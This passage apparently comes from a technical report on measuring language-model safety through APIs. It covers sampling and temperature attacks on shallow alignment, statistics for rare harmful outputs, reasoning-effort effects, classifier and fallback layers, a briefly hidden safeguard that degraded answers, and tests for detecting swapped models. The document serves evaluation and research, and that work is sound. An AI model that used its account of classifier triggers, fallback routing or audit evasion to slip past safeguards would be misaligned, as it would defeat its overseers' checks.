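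Qi and colleagues (2024) used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6 for most of their tests, so any first token with a probability of at least 60% was certain to be chosen. Compliant openings may therefore have had substantial probability on some requests, even though Llama's attack success rate without supplied tokens was 0%.

### What a rise with temperature indicates

A shallowly aligned model should be sensitive to temperature, because higher temperatures produce more openings that aren't refusals, and such a model tends to continue from them. For example, two models might both have the logit gap of 4, but after a compliant opening the first gives a harmful answer 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time. If temperature affected only the first token, raising it from 1 to 2 would increase the first model's harmful rate from 1.1% to 7.2%, and the second's from 0.09% to 0.6%.

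A small rise is harder to interpret. A third model might be as shallow as the first but have a logit gap of 8, and its harmful rate would rise from 0.02% to 1.1%. It would look much more like the deep model than the shallow one, because the results of temperature tests depend both on how strongly a model prefers to open with a refusal and on how it continues when it doesn't open with one. Prefill can separate these two factors where an API still allows it.

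Temperature affects every token, which limits how far a tester can raise it. For example, if a vocabulary had one sensible next token and 100,000 senseless ones, each with a logit 18 lower, the senseless tokens would have a combined probability of about 0.15% at a temperature of 1. At 2 they would have over 90%, and the answer would become gibberish within a few words. Real vocabularies are less extreme, but a high temperature still makes senseless tokens more likely, which can raise or lower the measured harmful rate. A judge looking for usable harmful content will count gibberish as safe, while a crude checker that only looks for refusal phrases will count it as compliance. Testers can detect the problem by running harmless requests at the same temperature and reporting how many of the answers make sense.

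### Tests that vary the settings

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only the generation settings could undo much of the safety of open models. Qi and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 20 temperatures, 20 values of top-p and nine of top-k. They drew one answer per setting, and a scorer picked the most harmful. After they deepened the model's alignment, the attack's success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct, the set of requests from the original study.

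Both versions of the model went through the same procedure, so the contrast between them is good evidence that depth matters. But the 54.9% is poor evidence of what the settings do, because the test also gave the model many chances to fail. If each of the 49 values got one try, and every try had a 1.6% chance of a harmful answer whatever the setting, about 55% of requests would still produce at least one. To isolate the effect of the settings, a tester would draw 49 answers per request at the default and compare that rate with the 54.9%.

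Later work separates the two more clearly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and a request counted as "flipped" if its label ever changed.

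| Model | Flipped across seeds at temperature 0 | Flipped across seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The flips became more common at higher temperatures, but compliance did not, and the rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that less coherent answers may be the reason, but that would need checking, since a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged and usually gives readable text. Whatever the reason, instability and harmfulness need to be measured separately.

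Many of the flips also reflect unclear rules. About 89% of the requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 on self-harm. When partial compliance counted as refusal, the average flip rate across all settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. A model may respond inconsistently to requests for song lyrics but consistently to requests about weapons, so an overall flip rate is a poor measure of alignment depth.

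The judge, which ran at its API's default temperature of 1.0, added some noise by labeling identical answers differently. Qwen 2.5's five answers at temperature 0 matched exactly for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those requests. For Llama, this happened with 1 request in 643. Testers who measure small differences in harmful rates should have the judge score some answers twice.

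### Repeating a request at default settings

If each try has an independent chance $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

A failure rate of 0.1% gives about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in 100 tries and a 63% chance in 1,000.

The same formula gives an upper bound on $p$ when no try produces a harmful answer. If 300 independent tries produce none, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives a bound of about 1%. For $N$ tries, the bound is approximately $3/N$, so getting it down to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tries without a harmful answer. That is affordable for a few requests. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so 30,000 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $180, plus a small amount for the input. Reasoning raises the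 cost, because customers pay for thinking tokens even when the API doesn't show them.

The 1% bound holds for that one prompt. The same request in other words could have a failure rate of 5%, and the 300 tries would give no hint of it. Claims about a whole class of requests need many prompts from that class. With $n$ randomly chosen prompts and $m$ tries on each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate $\hat{p}$ is

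$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nm}$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate of prompt $i$. Extra tries per prompt shrink only the second term. For a fixed budget of calls, the average is most precise with as many prompts as possible and one try on each.

Repeating each prompt also shows whether failures are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With one try per prompt, both have an average failure rate of 1%. After 100 tries per prompt, the first model has failed at least once on about 63% of prompts, and the second still on only 1%. An attack success rate based on the worst of several answers therefore cannot be interpreted unless the study also reports the number of tries.

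Larsen's advice on sample sizes concerns only how many answers are needed to find the majority label. For Llama at a temperature of 1, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. Majority labels suit studies of typical behavior but not of rare failures, since a prompt with one harmful answer in 20 gets the label "refusal". Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt combinations produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20.

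Independence can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. The tester should start a new conversation for every try, and if the developer changes the served model halfway through, the count mixes results from two systems. Repeats at temperature 0 are not a substitute for repeats at the default temperature. Answers at temperature 0 still vary, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. Llama gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. But the rate at which rounding changes an answer is not an estimate of $p$ at the temperature customers use.

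Watermarking, in which a developer leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text, is a newer complication for repeated queries. Anthropic announced on November 3, 2026, that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on certain platforms. Some watermarking methods replace part of the randomness in token choice with a secret rule that depends on the preceding words. Repeated answers to one prompt may then be more alike than independent draws, and 300 tries would provide less information than 300 independent ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe its method. A tester can roughly estimate the effect by repeating some harmless open-ended requests and checking how often the answers begin the same way.

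### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a large test involves far fewer queries than a popular model receives in use. The automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 involved around 100,000 model queries, and Anthropic notes that a test of this size is guaranteed to miss some very rare failures.

Jones and colleagues built their forecasts on the queries that come closest to failing. They call a query's chance of producing a given behavior its elicitation probability, $p_i$. If a deployed model answers $n$ queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

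$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when all the $p_i$ are equal. A few queries with high probabilities often account for much of this risk, and a small test set will probably contain none of them.

The forecast rests on a regularity in the upper tail. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

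$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-\gamma}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, for a tenfold increase in $n$. Two more tenfold steps at the same rate bring it to 3.9, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 2%. Jones and colleagues fitted the relation to the ten highest values in each test set.

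They tested it on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than using only the tail, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

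Outsiders can't get the token probabilities behind those forecasts, but a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a method closer to what they could do. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in three out of four cases.

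That is encouraging, but it took at least a million answers, and the method gets harder to use as models improve. It needs about ten queries with measurable probabilities, and a hundred samples per query can't reliably detect a probability well below 1%. When Jones and colleagues had fewer than ten such queries, they increased the number of samples to as many as 500 per query. If a model fails on its worst test query only once in 10,000 tries, even 500 samples would usually show no failures.

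The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the queries differ, although they point out that people who want harmful answers adapt to the model. They also didn't check whether the line holds for billions of queries. A low forecast is therefore weak reassurance, though a high one is a useful warning.

### Reasoning effort as a control

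Claude Opus 4.6 has four effort levels: low, medium, high and max. In its adaptive mode, where the model determines how much to reason, it reasons less often at lower effort levels.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests at low effort or with reasoning disabled. The finding came from an open-ended search in which twenty auditor models at a time investigated Opus 4.6, and a model then proposed twenty new directions based on what they found. This cycle ran about fifty times. Anthropic gives no rates for the effect, so its size is unknown.

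The fixed tests in the same system card show that the effect can look small on single requests. For these tests, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests in each of 14 policy areas. It reworded the harmful ones to make their intent less obvious and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones.

| Claude model | Harmful requests without a harmless response: standard → extended thinking | Harmless requests refused: standard → extended thinking |
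|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.95% → 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% → 1.65% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% → 1.81% | 7.15% → 4.87% |

Reasoning made both Opus models slightly safer and slightly less prone to needless refusals. It nearly doubled Haiku 4.5's failures on harmful requests, while the change for Sonnet 4.5 was within the margin of error. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make models safer, even among models from the same developer. Outsiders would also struggle to detect differences this small. A tester would need roughly 65,000 requests in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap for Opus 4.6, and HEx-PHI has 330.

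Haiku's pattern of complying more with both harmful and harmless requests also appears in open models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. The outcome stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

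A further experiment by Ri and colleagues suggests why extra reasoning may add little. They cut off chains of thought at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers already usually agreed on whether to refuse. Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point didn't change this. These are fairly small open models, though, and the results for Opus 4.5 show that reasoning can help on both counts.

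Reasoning may also improve a model's judgment more than its conduct. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When asked whether a task should stop, agents with thinking said yes for 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of matching harmless ones. Without thinking, the figures were 62% to 73% and 38% to 44%. Yet asking the question lowered the share of harmful actions the agents then confirmed by only 11.5 percentage points with thinking and 5.3 without. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that higher effort led to more refusals but did not eliminate unsafe answers when models had to infer a harmful aim from a long text.

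Varying reasoning effort therefore tests for a different weakness than varying temperature. A model that becomes less safe at low effort depends on its reasoning to recognize harm, which is different from failing to recover after a bad first token. If a study changes both settings at once, researchers can't tell which weakness they have found.

### The removal of the controls

Anthropic no longer accepts changes to sampling settings on its newer models. According to its migration guide for Claude Opus 5, non-default values of temperature, top-p or top-k return an error, as they already did on Opus 4.7. Non-default values can also return errors on Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. According to Anthropic's watermark announcement, text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark when a customer changes these settings, so that model apparently still accepts changes.

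The option to switch reasoning off is disappearing more gradually. Opus 4.8 reasons only if the customer turns reasoning on, whereas Opus 5 reasons by default. A test script that leaves the thinking setting unspecified will therefore test Opus 4.8 without reasoning and Opus 5 with it, and any difference in results could be mistaken for progress in safety training. Customers can still disable reasoning on Opus 5 at high effort or below, but not on Opus 5.5.

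OpenAI makes the availability of sampling controls depend on reasoning effort. According to a table compiled by users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, its reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, and GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only at effort "none". The table is unofficial. If the rule still applies to newer models, nobody outside OpenAI can vary the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, because its lowest effort setting is "low".

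| Model | Changing the sampling | Switching reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Returns an error | Off unless requested |
| Claude Opus 5 | Returns an error | Possible at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Returns an error | Not possible |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Unconfirmed | Only the reasoning at the start, at high effort or below |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed | Not possible |
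| GPT-5.2 | Temperature and top-p, with reasoning off | Possible, and the default |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unconfirmed | Not possible |

On a model that always reasons, a tester can still compare low effort with high. However, the same effort level may produce very different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens associated with each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises customers to test the levels again. Testers comparing models should therefore report the average number of thinking tokens along with the level.

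Adaptive reasoning adds a selection effect because the model determines which requests it reasons about. The API's response shows whether Claude produced a thinking block, even when the text is hidden, so a tester can separate answers with reasoning from those without. But the requests that led to reasoning may be harder, so a higher rate of harmful answers among them wouldn't show that reasoning caused the difference. A tester can avoid this selection effect by comparing effort levels on the same requests, with many tries at each level.

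## What actually answers an API request

Repeating a request thousands of times can give a precise failure rate, but that rate measures the whole system behind the API. Safeguard classifiers, hidden instructions and a second model may all affect the answer, and the developer can change any of them without changing the model's name or weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are an unusually clear public example, because Anthropic built both on the same weights but gave them different safeguards.

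### The path of a request

In a system with all the usual safeguards, an input classifier first reads the request and can block it. The server then adds any hidden instructions and passes the text to the model. As the model writes, an output classifier reads the answer and can cut it off. After a block, the system either returns a refusal or sends the request to a fallback model.

Real systems don't always separate these stages. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyberattacks with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a separate language model, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block it. Because the probe reads activations, it is specific to one model, so Anthropic had to train another on the same data for a public bug bounty on Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the filter therefore changes when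 the weights change, even if the developer's policy stays the same.

What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, requests flagged on Fable 5 went automatically to the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user got a notice. The API blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason, but customers could opt into fallback. According to an Anthropic support page, the same difference between the apps and the API applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Two testers could therefore send the same flagged request to Fable 5 on the same day, and the one using the app would score an answer from Opus 4.8 while the one using the API's default settings would score a block.

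### Why one score fits many systems

Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, and $\ell$ the share of those answers that the classifiers let through. The attack success rate that an outsider measures is

$$s = c \times \ell$$

If a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and classifiers let 5% of those answers through, the API returns harmful answers to 1% of the requests. An unfiltered model that complies with 1% of them would give the same result. More queries would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which system produced it.

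Alignment depth is even harder to recover, because it concerns how $c$ changes when a tester disturbs the model. Suppose a disturbance raises the score from 1% to 3%. The model's compliance may have risen from 20% to 60% while the classifiers still miss 5% of its answers. Or compliance may still be 20%, but the answers now look unusual enough that the classifiers miss 15% of them.

The simple product also needs the right $\ell$, measured on the harmful answers that this model gives to these requests. A developer's general figure for its classifiers will usually come from other texts. If $c_i$ and $\ell_i$ are the two rates for request $i$, the average score over all requests is

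$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\ell_i = \bar{c}\,\bar{\ell} + \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, \ell_i)$$

The covariance is positive when the model and the classifiers tend to fail on the same requests. For example, suppose 80% of requests are blunt and 20% are disguised. The model complies with 10% of the blunt requests, and the classifiers miss 1% of those answers. The model complies with 60% of the disguised requests, and the classifiers miss 21% of those answers. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the system's score is 2.6%, because disguising a request makes both layers more likely to fail. The covariance can also be negative, for instance if the developer builds its classifiers for the subjects on which the model is weakest.

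Fallback adds the second model's failures to the score. If the classifiers send 60% of the harmful requests to a fallback model that complies with 2% of them, the score rises by 1.2 percentage points. In the first example, the score would go from 1% to 2.2%, and more than half of the harmful answers would come from the fallback model, which the tester didn't mean to test.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

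Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much responses from the same weights can vary with the system around them. In one test, Anthropic sent single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, without deployment safeguards, responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them, and Fable 5, with its classifiers active, to 96.94%. The difference is within the margin of error, so these averages alone don't reveal any effect from Fable 5's extra safeguards.

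Fable 5's safeguards intervened often, but only on a few subjects. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, asks a model to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained full control on more than half of the flaws. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns. A tester who stopped each run after ten turns might have seen far fewer flags and attributed the results of the unflagged runs to the model.

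The system prompt affected the broad average more than the classifiers did. On the API without a system prompt, 3.06% of Fable 5's responses to the harmful requests were not harmless, compared with 1.49% with a near-final version of the chat app's system prompt. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, improved almost as much, from 2.54% to 1.21%, so the prompt is a more likely cause than the switching between models. The prompt also raised Fable 5's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%.

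An outside partner of Anthropic found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests the partner sent. That is a good result for the product, but almost any model behind strict classifiers would get it. Anthropic says cyber requests trigger the classifiers so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 when fallback is on, and it didn't report separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

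Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Fallback was far more common in Anthropic's audit with the production classifiers on. Safety tests concentrate on the requests that the classifiers are designed to catch, so the named model is less likely to answer in a safety test than in ordinary use.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison between the two versions, because only vetted partners have access to Mythos 5. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula makes a similar complaint about several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, some of which depend on internal tools or on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found the same practice across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

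### The hidden safeguard on AI development requests

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic's launch post named three areas in which it would visibly fall back to another model: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, preserved the original passage on his weblog.

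The passage listed three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations to shift its behavior in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a server could switch on for selected requests. With the last two methods, the customer would get an answer from an altered model under the original model's name.

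Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Ten thousand typical requests would include about three affected ones, so a random sample of answers is unlikely to reveal the safeguard unless it is very large. Anthropic's reason for the safeguard was that it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

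Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same kind of research. According to Goldman, the critics agreed that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

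Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it. It said a visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic also warned, as Goldman reported, that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

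That explanation describes a real conflict. The notices that let a tester separate the model from its classifiers also show an attacker where the classifiers trigger. I don't think

 

the conflict justifies silence, though, at least for anyone who needs to interpret a measurement, because a silent safeguard removes the only direct evidence of what answered.

The hidden safeguard probably had little effect on published refusal rates, since standard sets of harmful requests don't include requests for help with training language models. But the same methods would work on other subjects. If a developer steered its model away from harm only on flagged requests, the model would refuse in its own words, without an error or notice. It could even refuse partway through an answer that began harmfully, so an outsider would mistake the steering for deep alignment.

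Anthropic also revised the system card on June 11, replacing the description of the hidden safeguard with a description of the visible fallback, and noted the replacement in a changelog. A study that relies on the card should therefore give the date of the version it used, as it would for the model.

### What refusal and fallback notices reveal

For its recent models, Anthropic documents how a customer's program can tell a classifier's response from the model's. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases: a classifier's refusal, which carries the stop reason "refusal"; a failed input check, which returns an error; and the model's own refusal, which arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the categories of refusal and the records the API keeps when a second model takes over.

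| What the tester receives | Probable source | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that declines | The model | Whether hidden instructions caused the refusal |
| Stop reason "refusal", no text | A classifier | What the model would have written |
| Stop reason "refusal" after partial text | A classifier, during the answer | Whether the rest would have been harmful |
| A fallback notice and another model's name | A classifier, then the fallback model | How the requested model would have finished |
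| An error with code 400 | An input check | How the model would have responded |

These signals can separate the two systems that both score 1%. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to the filtered system, with fallback switched off. The model would give 200 harmful answers, but the classifiers stop 190 of them and also block 300 requests that the model would have refused. The tester sees 10 harmful answers, 490 blocks and 500 safe answers. Any of the blocks could have hidden a harmful answer, so the model's own compliance rate is somewhere between 1% and 50%. The unfiltered system has no blocks, so its model's rate is 1%. The tester still can't find the filtered model's true rate of 20%, but can report that the filtered system's score depends heavily on something other than the model.

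Streaming, in which the API sends the answer piece by piece, can narrow the range. If a block arrives after several sentences, the tester can see from the text whether the model had begun to decline or to comply. Anthropic advises customers to treat this partial text as incomplete and discard it. That is sensible for a product, but a tester who did the same would lose some of the best evidence.

The signals have weaknesses, including the stop reason, which Anthropic's documentation describes inconsistently. In a billing guide for Fable 5, Anthropic writes that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appear as "refusal", and that the category shows which classifier acted. According to its page on streaming, however, the model's own refusals are ordinary text. The guide may describe an earlier version of the system. On either account, a refusal with a named category, such as "cyber"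 or "bio", is good evidence that a classifier acted. A refusal without a category is ambiguous, and Anthropic says that a missing category is a normal result.

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger the cyber, biology, AI development and general-harm refusal categories, so a named category doesn't prove that the request was harmful. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for refusals that arrive before any output if the category is biology, AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because it says it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber and general-harm categories, which suggests that false positives are more common there. Testers can measure false positives by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject.

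Fallback can skew tests that repeat a request. After a conversation falls back, the API stores which model answered for about an hour and can send later requests in that conversation straight to that model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. The API identifies a conversation by a coded fingerprint of its opening messages, so it might treat 300 repeats of one request as the same conversation. The tester would then have one try on the requested model and up to 299 on the fallback. The later responses include no notice of a handover, because no model declined those requests, so a program that checks only for the notice would miss the switch. Each response still lists the model that wrote it, and a per-attempt usage record shows that a fallback model ran.

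A single answer can also come from two models. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer and fallback is on, the second model continues from the first one's text. This resembles partial-turn prefill with text that a classifier has just flagged. A judge that rates the whole answer would mix the behavior of both models. Without streaming, the API drops the first model's partial text and the fallback model starts again, so the same request can test something different depending on whether it is streamed. The cleanest design is to switch fallback off and count every block.

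Some measurement errors come from the tester's own software. A classifier's refusal arrives as a successful response, often with no text, so a script that checks for API errors will miss it. If the script sends the empty text to a judge, the judge will probably call it safe, and the test will count the classifier's refusal as safe behavior by the model. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, avoids this by recording such refusals separately as "content_filter", along with their categories.

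Even careful logging can't reveal an intervention that the developer has chosen not to report. Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development, for example, would have produced a normal stop reason and the expected model name. A notice is therefore good evidence of an intervention, but the absence of a notice is much weaker evidence that there was none.

### Checking that the model is the same

A tester who distrusts the model name can compare the API's answers with those from a trusted reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample statistical problem, testing whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

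Their test, based on a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, needs only text. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. If $\bar{k}$ is the average count, the statistic is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

where $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the API. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To find out whether 4 is unusual, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high, the test reports a difference.

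Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The altered versions had either a watermark or quantized weights, which providers store with less precision to save money. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but its power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

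Whole-model swaps were easier to catch. Among 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, the test detected every swap with 100% power except between some Llama models, where power fell to about 75%. The researchers then bought samples from 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released. No audit cost more than $1. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed, and the paper discloses this.)

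If a model's weights are open, anyone can run it and compare its answers with the API's. For a closed model, testers can only compare against the developer's own API or answers they saved from it earlier. Comparing against the developer's API can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a dishonest developer. Saved answers can show that something has changed since they were collected, but not whether they came from the advertised model in the first place.

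Later work has concentrated on resellers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyzed ways a provider could avoid detection, such as substituting a model on only some requests or recognizing benchmark questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to well-known models. One shadow API's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on two sets of science and mathematics questions. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't guarantee a faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled questions.

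Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made the check cheaper by using prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a random number or a color. Models have stable preferences in these choices that differ from one model to another. An audit takes five such prompts and 250 requests, with an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048 across the four models for which they calculated it. They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and reported high detection rates when one model fully replaced another.

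Partial replacement is much harder to detect. If a provider sends a random share $\pi$ of requests to a substitute, the difference between the API's output distribution and the real model's is $\pi$ times what it would be under full replacement. Gao and colleagues' statistic estimates a squared distance, so the signal shrinks by a factor of $\pi^2$, to a hundredth of its full size when 10% of requests go to the substitute. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated $\pi$ with errors that fell as the number of requests grew, but they assumed that $\pi$ was the same for every prompt. A provider could violate that assumption by recognizing the audit prompts and sending only those to the real model.

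For a similar reason, these tests miss safeguards that only certain subjects trigger. A request for a random color wouldn't trigger Fable 5's classifiers, and it wouldn't have triggered the model's original hidden safeguard either. Two endpoints could agree perfectly on harmless prompts but differ completely on requests about viruses. Running the comparison on harmful prompts would reveal that difference but wouldn't show whether it came from the weights, the instructions or the classifiers.

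The tests can also report a difference when the weights are the same. Miao and colleagues found that small changes in settings caused this for some models. Gao and colleagues' test can detect a watermark, so it might report a difference between older samples and those with Anthropic's new watermark. False alarms also happen by chance. A laboratory that tests an unchanged model every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat the test before concluding that the model has changed.

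The system behind a closed model's name can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and describes its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June 2026. Access can also be interrupted. After the launch, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all users for a time. A laboratory that measured Fable 5 before and after the interruption would need evidence that it had tested the same system.

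Evaluators could detect some changes to the system behind an API by sending two sets of prompts on the same day at regular intervals. Harmless prompts track the model and its general settings, and harmful ones track refusals, blocks and fallbacks. If the share of blocks jumps while the answers to the harmless prompts stay the same, the developer has probably changed its classifiers. If the model itself refuses more often but the share of blocks doesn't rise, the cause could be a hidden instruction for sensitive subjects, a small change to the weights that the harmless prompts missed, or unannounced steering.

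## How interface restrictions shape published comparisons

Comparing safety robustness fairly requires running the same test on every model, which current APIs rarely allow. The table combines the access rules from the preceding sections for some of the main developers' current models and includes open-weight models for contrast.

| Model | Partial-turn prefill | Token probabilities | Changes to sampling | Fine-tuning |
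|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No setting as of 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not offered in 2025; unconfirmed since | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | Not offered in 2025; unconfirmed since | With reasoning off | Unconfirmed | No |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not in the launch notes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unconfirmed | No, according to a forum reply | Unconfirmed | Yes |
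| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these models accept plain requests, as many as the tester can pay for, but two closed models may share almost no other form of access. Customers can fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash but apparently can't read its token probabilities, and for GPT-6 Luna it is the other way round.

### Different tests for different models

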